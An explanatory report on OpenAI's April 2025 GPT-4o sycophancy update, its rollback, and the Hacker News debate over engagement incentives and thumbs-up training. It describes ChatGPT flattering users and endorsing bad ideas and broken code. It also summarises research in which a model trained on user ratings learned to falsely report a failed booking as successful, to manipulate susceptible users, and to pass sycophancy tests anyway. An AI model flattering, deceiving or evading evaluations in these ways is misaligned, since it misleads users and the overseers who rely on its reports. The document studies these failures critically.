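# Hacker News reaction to the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback, April to May 2025

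## The GPT-4o update, the rollback and the Hacker News thread

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, a short one on April 29 and a longer one on May 2. The technical term for the fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Many users called it "glazing".

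GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) introduced it in May 2024 as the company's flagship, and OpenAI kept revising it under the same name. By April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count.

Programmers argued about the episode on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, where users vote on links and comments. The largest part of the argument took place under a link to OpenAI's April 29 post (the "main thread" below). About nine months later, the link had 557 points, according to a copy on frontpage, a site that republishes Hacker News discussions. Those points measure interest in the link, not agreement with any comment under it. Because the commenters are pseudonymous and self-selected, the thread is good evidence of which arguments people made but not of how common each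 view was.

Programmers had a practical stake because a model that changes under a fixed name can break the work that depends on it. The commenter keyle wanted to "keep paying for the original 4o". Another, cadamsdotcom, asked why a language model should not behave the same way every time it is used, as a hammer does. RainyDayTmrw wondered whether a program that requests "4o" always gets the same model. That depended on the exact name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the label "chatgpt-4o-latest" always pointed to the newest ChatGPT version, and OpenAI offered developers its GPT-4.1 models as a steadier choice.

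The argument soon spread beyond reliability, as commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI was tuning ChatGPT for engagement (how much and how often people use a product, rather than how much it benefits them), whether models should be trained on users' ratings at all, and how much harm a flattering chatbot could do.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25. Its release notes for Friday listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users complained at once. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first conceded the problem that same Friday, when he promised a fix and agreed with a user on X who wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man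 like lately". A day later, The Decoder quoted Altman as saying that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality but that it "glazes too much".

Over the weekend people posted examples. One Reddit user shared ChatGPT's feedback on what the user described as a draft school paper. The feedback began "Bro. This is incredible." *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the author Tim Urban, who pasted some chapters of a manuscript into ChatGPT and reported feeling "like Mark Twain".

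On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though some parts of it were very good. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation and can change without retraining the model. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the change as a "first fix". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced McLaughlin's post and compared the old and new wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025).

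The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours, which OpenAI said was necessary to keep the service stable. On April 29, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that the company hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduced his post. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone was back on the older version by late Tuesday.

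OpenAI later wrote that it had spent two days monitoring the update and that the problem was clear "by Sunday", but Altman had already acknowledged a version of it on Friday. He also blamed "the last couple" of updates, but the rollback removed only one. An earlier GPT-4o update, listed in the release notes for March 27, stayed in place. Some commenters in the main thread had noticed flattery well before late April. One of them, im3w1l, had complained about it roughly a month earlier and guessed at an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of users on the old one. The guess may be wrong, since the March update would explain the timing equally well. Either way, the rollback returned people to a model that some of them already found too agreeable.

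### OpenAI's two explanations

According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had meant the update to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". It used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach the model how to behave. OpenAI wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

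Most of the remedies in that post are general. OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts, build more guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release and widen its evaluations. It also said it would change how it collected feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It planned to give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, because it reasoned that no single default could suit 500 million people.

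Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that the company had published such a post on its news site at all. Several journalists had already been in touch about the story. In the main thread, a commenter called flakiness made a similar complaint, having hoped to learn how OpenAI trained the model but found "no such substance". SeanAnderson welcomed a "(light) post mortem" but thought the behaviour was so obviously bad that OpenAI should have acted sooner.

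Three days later, OpenAI published a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which no longer attributed the problem to short-term feedback alone. It described several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal (a score given to a model's answers in training, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment.

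The larger part of the post deals with a different matter, how the update got past the company's checks. OpenAI reviewed each new model in four ways:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and chat, with some that covered personality and general usefulness.
- In "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model at length and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful.
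- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to follow progress and not to stop a release.
- Small A/B tests gathered thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a limited number of users.

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. In the vibe checks, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI admitted that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

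This is the most damaging admission in either post, because OpenAI had foreseen the problem and still had no test to detect it in a new model. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already said the assistant should not flatter users, as Nolan had pointed out on April 29.

OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's second explanation corrects some guesses in the main thread, which opened before it appeared. One commenter, theletterf, had asked whether OpenAI tested such changes at all. Another, practice9, supposed that staff used the company's reasoning models almost exclusively and so never noticed how GPT-4o had changed. A third, nickdothutton, concluded that "OpenAI employees thought it was just fine." In fact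 OpenAI had tested the model extensively, and some of its staff had noticed something. Managers gave too little weight to a vague warning when the metrics were good, which is arguably harder to fix than a missing test.

OpenAI undertook to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
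- add, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model before launch;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain the known limitations of each.

The promise to block launches is the firmest of these, since outsiders could conceivably see OpenAI keep or break it. OpenAI gave no measure or date for its promises to "improve" evaluations. The commitment to announce changes mattered a lot to people who build on the models. In August 2024, OpenAI had told users that it would like to describe exactly how a new version's answers differed, but that it was still researching how to measure such differences. In its second explanation, OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had begun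 to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not treated as a primary focus, and said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

The new post changed Willison's opinion. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was "delighted" by a "much more in-depth" account and compared it to a good outage postmortem, in which engineers explain why a service failed and how to prevent a repeat. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is a fair reading, though the testers had raised a concern about tone but had not named the fault.

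### Parody, complaint and argument

Much of the main thread is joking. The commenter whatnow37373 replied to OpenAI's announcement in the voice of the withdrawn model. The reply began "Wow - What an excellent update!", praised the company's "real courage and commitment" and offered to write a future update plan, including code. One reader predicted that comments from that week would baffle anyone who found them five years later. Another didn't understand the joke, and coremoff explained it. A remark by manmal that OpenAI's own post had "a sycophantic vibe too" led to a long dispute about whether em dashes show that a text was written by a machine.

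The complaints were more specific. The commenter keyle said ChatGPT would write "Solid work!" and then supply broken code. Another commenter, onlyrealcuzzo, had submitted the same technical documentation to four chatbots. Google's Gemini harshly criticized it for small errors and for suiting no particular audience, and Claude and Grok gave similar feedback, but ChatGPT gave it ten out of ten in two categories and 8.5 for accuracy. This is one person's trial on one document, but it is better evidence than most of the thread offers because the other three chatbots serve as a comparison.

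Other people doubted that flattery was the only problem. Sai_Praneeth found the updated model overconfident as well. When asked about GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a training method), it invented "generalized relativistic policy optimization", and with web search on, it proposed "goods receipt purchase order".

A few commenters went against the general mood. MichaelAza had told ChatGPT in its settings to be dry and a little cynical, and liked the new version because it finally followed those instructions. The commenter intellectronica thought giving in to "the twitter crowds" was OpenAI's worse mistake, since people who use a consumer chatbot should expect it to change. The user rvz suspected a publicity stunt but offered no evidence. Others replied that a company growing that fast didn't need one and would hardly damage its own reputation for it.

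Willison told his blog readers not to miss the top comment on Hacker News, which he called "savage", but he did not quote it. Votes reorder comments over time, so the stored copy of the thread does not show which one he meant.

Willison, who posts on Hacker News as simonw, linked to the thread's favourite example, a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had praised a literal "shit on a stick" business idea as genius and advised investing $30,000 in it. In the reply Willison quoted on the blog, ChatGPT called the product "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and credited the user with "incredible instinct".

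One commenter, clysm, said the exchange was fake because the prompt and the answer were in exactly the same style. Willison replied that the similarity was a reason to think it was real, since OpenAI's system prompt had told the model to match the user's tone. Another commenter, kromem, said the answer had "very clear tells" of GPT-4o and resembled many other samples from the same few days. Together, these replies answer the objection about style, but they don't prove that the exchange took place.

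jsbg raised a better objection after looking at the full answer, saying that its market analysis "basically says this isn't the best idea". If so, the passage people shared made the model look more foolish than the whole reply did. thih9 also defended the answer, pointing out that people do sell such merchandise and that an enthusiastic human might have answered the same way. But getnormality linked to what looked like a more sensible run and found that even there the model accepted the claim of market appeal at face value, when it should have asked who would enjoy such a gift.

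Another comment reads in full, "Looks like that was a hoax." This is weak evidence that the business plan example was fake, because the stored copy does not show which comment it answers, and the thread had by then moved on to a second Reddit example, about a user who had stopped taking medication. The commenter jug more usefully suggested trying the same prompts on the restored model, and expected that it would not be very resilient either.

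## Was ChatGPT being tuned to keep people talking?

Many people in the main thread suspected that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT flattering to hold users' attention. They had noticed that the model complimented users and then ended its answers by offering to do more.

The commenter dpfu called this "linguistic design as an engagement device". gukov described glazing as "the infinite scroll of AI", a reference to social media feeds that keep loading new posts as the reader scrolls. Another commenter, sumitkumar, asked ChatGPT for a simple test app and accepted every offer that followed to see how far it would go. ChatGPT praised the idea and offered a market analysis, which put the market at 2 to 20 billion dollars. It then offered a one-page pitch for investors, a slide deck and a Keynote file of the deck. sumitkumar thought this "more dangerous than instagram", which had only led to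 gym visits, tourist spots and some plastic purchases. anshulbhide considered the offers clear engagement bait but found them helpful in certain cases.

caseyy gave the accusation a commercial motive. A huge number of people use ChatGPT as an enabler, friend or therapist, caseyy wrote, and many would stop paying if it no longer flattered them. The comment compared this to romance scams, in which the scammer first showers the victim with affection, and noted that technology companies already make emotional appeals to customers who try to cancel ("We will be heartbroken!"). caseyy suggested that paying users try Monday, a version of ChatGPT that mocks them, and see whether they felt like unsubscribing. ahoka was blunter about the flattery: "this was not a bug, but something someone decided to do."

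### Goedecke's "dark pattern"

The blogger Sean Goedecke, who works at a company that builds AI tools, made a similar argument in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* (2025), published the day before OpenAI's first explanation. He argued that praise is a dark pattern when it makes people spend more time talking to a language model. A dark pattern is an interface that steers users against their own interests, such as one that lets them subscribe with one click but makes them phone to cancel.

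Goedecke thought the developers complaining on Twitter objected because the model flattered so clumsily that it broke the illusion. They were not typical of OpenAI's users, and Goedecke did not take the backlash as proof that people dislike flattery. The essay compares a model that flatters more skillfully to TikTok's feed and describes how it could trap someone. A person convinced by the model that they are a genius publishes a "groundbreaking" blog post, meets indifference or criticism, and goes back to the model for comfort.

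Hacker News discussed the essay at the start of December 2025, seven months after the rollback. Some commenters objected that sycophancy isn't a dark pattern because it emerged from training without AI companies intending it. In replies added to the essay, Goedecke argued that dark patterns can be accidental, since a customer who can't cancel because an "unsubscribe" button is broken doesn't care whether anyone broke it deliberately. Goedecke also argued that sycophancy is largely deliberate, because companies want high benchmark scores and returning users.

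The reply about the button doesn't fit well with the essay's definition of dark patterns as "designed to trick users". A broken cancel button is an ordinary fault unless the company sees cancellations fall and leaves it broken. Esben Kran, who helped develop a benchmark for dark patterns in chatbots, included this kind of neglect when he told VentureBeat that the pursuit of profit and engagement may lead developers to "introduce or tolerate" sycophancy.

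Goedecke's most direct evidence for the claim that companies flatter deliberately is a post by Mikhail Parakhin, whom the essay calls an AI insider. Parakhin recalled that when "we" first gave a model memory, people took offence at the profiles it wrote of them, such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". The developers hid the profiles, and "hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Parakhin names no company in the quoted post. The account also suggests a different motive, since developers may flatter people to avoid offending them without trying to keep them talking.

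### The flat-fee defence

In the main thread, imgabe asked why OpenAI would want longer conversations, since it showed no ads and its users paid either nothing or a fixed monthly fee, so every extra message only raised its costs. imgabe compared the business to a gym, which profits most from members who pay each month and never come. Padding replies would make sense only with developers who pay by the amount of text, imgabe argued, and would be "nefarious" in that case.

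derektank defended the same business model from the customer's side. Facebook's interests diverged from those of its users because they were not its customers. A company that earns its money directly from users, through subscriptions or usage charges, has more reason to serve them. derektank accepted that this might sound naive.

SeanAnderson agreed that OpenAI wanted to maximize engagement but denied that crude flattery could do it. The update felt good to SeanAnderson at first, but after a while its witty phrasing seemed placating, and SeanAnderson's trust in the model "dropped sharply". SeanAnderson thought OpenAI was unlikely to aim for one heavy session followed by disgust a few sessions later.

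Other commenters suggested several ways in which an unpaid conversation could be worth its cost:

- It supplies training data. piva00 argued that AI companies had used up the internet, books and videos, so private conversations and ratings were an asset that no competitor could copy.
- It impresses investors. cvwright thought OpenAI probably needed the engagement numbers for its next round of funding.
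- It creates subscribers. theodric expected free users to come to depend on ChatGPT, run out of their allowance and pay. nialv7 thought this explained why the free GPT-4o flattered people while o3, a reasoning model for paying users, did not.
- It could lead to sales. jll29 cited unverified reports of a "buy this" button in ChatGPT's code, along with OpenAI's own page about shopping.

None of these commenters had inside evidence. nialv7's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is suggestive, but the two models were built for different uses and may have differed for other reasons. caseyy's point about cancellations is a stronger answer to the gym comparison, because it applies even to subscribers whose conversations lose money. A gym profits from absent members only while they keep paying. If people cancel a chatbot they no longer enjoy, OpenAI has a reason to please them whatever each message costs.

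krackers replied to derektank that a subscription business would also want users to form a long-term bond, since that makes it harder to switch to a competitor. It would turn up the flattery just enough to hold people "without being too obvious". If krackers was right, SeanAnderson's experience showed only that OpenAI had overdone it.

### The promise of long-term satisfaction

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. esafak welcomed this, saying that the software industry should pay more attention to long-term value even though it is harder to estimate. bigyabai dismissed the promise as "marketing speak" and doubted that attitudes inside the company had changed. bigyabai wrote that proving dedication to users takes a lot more than undoing one update.

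adastra22 objected that the industry already pays close attention to the long term, but in order to extract value from users, and gave Facebook as the example. esafak thought Facebook had done the opposite and had hollowed out its long-term value for the sake of short-term engagement. They were using "value" in two senses, what a user gets from a product and what a company gets from a user.

im3w1l's worry follows from that ambiguity. A company cannot observe satisfaction over months directly, but it can easily count who comes back. To im3w1l, the promise sounded like reinforcement learning on user retention, in which training would reward the model for whatever made people return. That could have "some undesired effects", since people return to things that are bad for them as well as to things that help.

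Much of the thread conflated whether anyone at OpenAI intended the flattery with whether the company stood to gain from it even if nobody did. ahoka's accusation holds only if someone intended it, but the arguments from krackers and Goedecke don't require intent, because a company that keeps any change that raises its metrics may end up with a flattering model that nobody asked for.

### How OpenAI chose the update

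Later reporting supports the charge about incentives much better than the charge about intent. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They found that engineers had made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

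Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The team thought it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The article places this before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

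By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. In early 2023 it had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who oversaw the April update as head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. The commenter rfoo had guessed that someone from Instagram had joined OpenAI and nobody had stopped them. The Times reported that OpenAI had hired many people from large technology companies that try to keep users on their screens, but it did not trace the update to any of them.

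ahoka was therefore right that someone made a decision, but it was a decision to launch. Nobody in the Times account set out to make the model flatter people, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid. The company's own inquiry blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. The rollback involved a similar choice. OpenAI went back no further than the already flattering March version, called GG, because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. That is tolerance of flattery, though for the sake of ability and not of engagement.

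HH's results also count against SeanAnderson's argument that flattery could not retain people, at least over the period of the test, whose length the Times did not give. SeanAnderson had also liked the update at first, and a short test could easily have ended before users tired of it as he did.

im3w1l's fear came partly true. As far as the reporting goes, OpenAI did not reward the model in training for bringing people back, but it did use daily return to choose between finished versions. If a company makes enough versions and keeps the one people return to most, the effect is similar.

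The Wall Street Journal reported further evidence of the incentive in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025). OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the answers people chose in side-by-side comparisons. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but usage increased. In a passage of the article that Low (2025) reposted, a person who had worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as "like a 'wow' bump". This evidence concerns GPT-4o's training in general, not only the withdrawn update, but it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had nothing to gain.

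OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but a count of returning users cannot distinguish people ChatGPT helped from people who used it compulsively.

In August 2025 OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, which a company interested only in engagement might not have done. Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

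### Advertising arrives

imgabe's argument depended on the absence of ads. That premise held for the rest of 2025. In December, Virginia Business carried a report that OpenAI had not yet tried to sell ads on ChatGPT and that Altman was delaying work on them. Most users were on the free version, so the gym's ideal customer, who pays and stays away, was never typical of ChatGPT.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT. It began a trial on February 9 and opened a self-service system for advertisers on May 5, according to Coinlive. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it would show ads to people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Both groups could avoid ads by upgrading to Plus or Pro, and free users could also avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day.

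That last option supports half of imgabe's argument. Messages do cost OpenAI money, which is why it gives fewer of them to people who refuse ads. But ads can now cover the cost. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says that the system considers the current conversation when it picks an ad and that OpenAI bills advertisers by views or valid clicks. A longer conversation gives OpenAI more chances to show ads, so the flat-fee defence is now much weaker for Free and Go users. It still applies to Plus and Pro. The Go plan also weakens derektank's contrast between paying users and advertisers, because its subscribers pay OpenAI directly and also see ads.

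Hacker News commenters returned to the subject in a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to advertising*. bad_haircut72 predicted that ChatGPT would now optimize for "engagement and time on platform" and become useless as a tool. thornewolf pointed out that OpenAI had specifically said it would not do this. rurp believed the promise for now but expected OpenAI to follow Google and Facebook in the medium term. The ads, which began in February 2026, give OpenAI a stronger reason to prolong conversations than it had in April 2025, but they cannot show what it wanted then.

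### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. A Hacker News thread about the removal had 428 points in the copy on frontpage. In it, andy99 reported that Altman had already promised to restore the model because of popular demand.

corysama, summarizing the mood on Reddit, wrote that GPT-5 was less inclined to "have a nice conversation for hours and hours" and more inclined to give a short, targeted answer. This suited professionals, corysama thought, but not people who wanted to spend as little as possible on an artificial friend or therapist that used a lot of computing time. andy99 likewise wondered how much of the new release was about cutting costs. Both comments fit imgabe's picture of a company that would like some of its users to talk less.

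Commenters disagreed about whether the protesters deserved sympathy. jelder welcomed the change because "these things make bad friends and worse therapists". moralestapia asked why it should matter if someone found the model useful in those roles, and chowells answered that people are easily fooled into believing that something harmful is helping them. svachalek thought a substantial number of ChatGPT users had been "selecting for maximum sycophancy".

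The protests support Goedecke's suspicion that irritated programmers were a poor guide to what other people wanted. They do not show that people wanted the flattery of late April, because the GPT-4o the protesters missed was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. Some will have missed its manner, and others a tool they had learned to use. dragonwriter made the point about losing a tool, comparing the protesters to businesses that lose a model they have built a product on.

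OpenAI later set February 13, 2026, as the date for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It was willing to disappoint its most attached users, but few of them remained. By then, according to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o each day. They complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, had extra guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o.

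Goedecke now suspects that newer models flatter people more skilfully. Goedecke's *Advanced AI sycophancy* (2026) argues that intelligent people dislike open praise but enjoy mild criticism they can easily rebut. When Goedecke asked for comments on drafts, a model would sometimes recommend reordering an argument, and a fresh copy of the same model would then recommend the original order. This may be the subtler flattery that krackers predicted, but a model would also reverse its advice if it had no consistent way of judging the order.

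## Thumbs-up feedback and the other suspected causes

Commercial pressure can explain why OpenAI kept a version that people returned to, but not how training made it so flattering. OpenAI largely blamed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several people in the main thread had already suspected the ratings after reading only the first explanation. Others suspected the system prompt, the use of any human preferences, or a model that followed instructions too closely.

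### How a rating becomes a reward

In its second explanation, OpenAI described how it updates a model. It first trains a base model on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt and OpenAI scores the answers with reward signals and adjusts the model based on the scores. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

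Users had rated only past answers, so OpenAI needed a way to use those ratings to score new ones. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thought that OpenAI had trained a reward model, a second model that predicts whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Standard reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has picked the better one. A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, which makes this design unusual but, in Lambert's view, possible.

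The new thumbs-up signal could dilute the primary signal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average with 30% of the weight on thumbs-up, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

| Weight on thumbs-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
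|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The primary signal scores honesty higher by the same margin in every row, but its weight keeps falling. OpenAI believed something similar had happened, and that its primary signal had limited sycophancy until the combined changes reduced that signal's weight. The company did not publish the weights or say what the primary signal measures.

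The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspected had happened. Suppose two changes each move 15 percentage points of weight to thumbs-up, starting from 30%. Either change alone brings the weight to 45%, and the honest answer still scores higher, by about 0.67 to 0.63. Both together bring it to 60%, and the flattering answer scores higher, so a company that tested each change separately would miss the problem.

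### Whether the ratings were new to training

The commenter andyferris was alarmed that OpenAI was "now actually training models directly based on users' thumbs up/thumbs down". The word "now" implied that the practice was new, which OpenAI had not said at that point. In its first explanation, OpenAI described the ratings as a routine way of teaching models to apply its principles, and faulted only this update's emphasis on short-term feedback.

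The second explanation fits andyferris's reading better because it says the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the ratings. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's longer post, was surprised that the company had collected the ratings for a couple of years but appeared to be using them this way for the first time. Goedecke took the post to mean that OpenAI had never used them for reinforcement learning before.

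OpenAI did not say that outright. It may have used the ratings less directly at first, for example to choose training examples, and then turned them into a reward signal for the April update. Both explanations would then be true, though the first left out the most important part. If the signal was new, OpenAI had little experience with its effects when it released a model trained on it to hundreds of millions of people.

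### What a click measures

andyferris wanted OpenAI to stop training on the ratings altogether. People should read the feedback, look for trends and direct research towards the problems they find. andyferris compared the current method to Facebook's use of engagement, which produces a short-term emotion and ruins the platform, and added that a model's value lies in knowing things its users don't. An echo chamber has less of that value.

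kmacdough made the general form of this argument by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There are a thousand ways to get more thumbs-up clicks, kmacdough wrote, and only a few of them benefit users. A company that chases a bad target may take years to go wrong, but a model in training tries out far more ways of raising its score. kmacdough's counterexample was Google, which learned to count a search as successful when the person did *not* come straight back.

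mvkel thought the fault lay in when people give their ratings. In the Pepsi Challenge, a blind taste test, people tend to prefer the sweeter of two drinks after a sip but the less sweet one over a whole can. A thumbs-up is a verdict on a sip. This is close to OpenAI's own first diagnosis, and it suggests a milder remedy than andyferris's, which is to keep the ratings but collect them later.

The clicks also come from an unusual group of people. karmakaze had never clicked either thumb and had only chosen between two answers when ChatGPT offered them. Lambert had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since frustration is an obvious motive for a thumbs-down. OpenAI likewise described the thumbs-down as the informative signal, because it usually means something went wrong. None of them suggested training only on complaints, which would not fully solve the problem because people also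 complain when a model tells them they are wrong.

Research since the rollback supports the suspicion that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for some participants and as unjustified for others. Participants who got the flattering version rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues put the difference at 9% for quality and 13% for willingness to return.

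These differences are moderate, and the experiment probably overstates how much people like flattery itself, because it compared the flattering model with one told to find fault rather than one free to judge each case on its merits. Participants also gave their ratings straight after a single conversation, so the results don't cover longer use, mvkel's "whole can". There is a strong reason not to use such ratings as a reward: participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so many could not have marked an answer down for flattery even if they disliked flattery in principle.

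OpenAI could have known that training directly on such feedback was risky. Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described an experiment with this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on its conversations with simulated users, who rated them thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the simulated user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

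The model had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these settings, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and treated everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated ratings did not represent real users in every setting. Their results show what a model can learn from bad ratings, but they did not measure how bad ChatGPT's ratings were.

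They also give a reason to doubt one of OpenAI's remedies. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' safety scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The sycophancy evaluations that OpenAI promised would probably have caught the crude flattery of the model it withdrew in April, but they might miss a model that flattered only some people.

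### Whether all training on human preference is to blame

daemonologist thought the ratings had only made an old problem visible. Language models had always tended towards sycophancy, daemonologist wrote, because of "a fundamental weakness of training on human preference", and this release happened to reach the point where the public noticed. gwd disagreed, recalling that very early models would defend their mistakes or imply that the user had caused them. hexaga replied that those models had probably not gone through RLHF at all. A model trained to cater to human preferences will also cater to the preference for flattery, hexaga argued, though with a question mark after the word "necessarily".

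o11c denied that the flaw was fundamental and blamed a choice that companies make in training. They mark down answers of the form "you're a dumbass", which o11c believed real people would prefer both to give and to receive. If that were true, a company could fix the problem by letting its models be ruder. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues make it doubtful, at least for people discussing their own conflicts, since participants there preferred the model that took their side. o11c could still be right that the flaw is a matter of choice, because a company can decide not to reward everything people like.

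The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), analysed human preferences that Anthropic had collected to make models more helpful. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but people also favoured truthful answers. The model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy. So hexaga was right that preference training can make sycophancy worse, but it was not the only source.

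*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes sycophancy worse. In the idealized version of RLHF that it analyses, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. In the invented example, with 60% of the weight on thumbs-up, the flattering answer's reward is only 0.08 higher than the honest answer's. If the model at first gives both answers equally often, training makes it flatter 60% of the time with β at 5 and 83% of the time with β at 20. If thumbs-up has only 30% of the weight, training with β at 20 cuts flattery to 4%. Stronger training therefore magnifies whichever preference the reward contains, including a preference for honesty.

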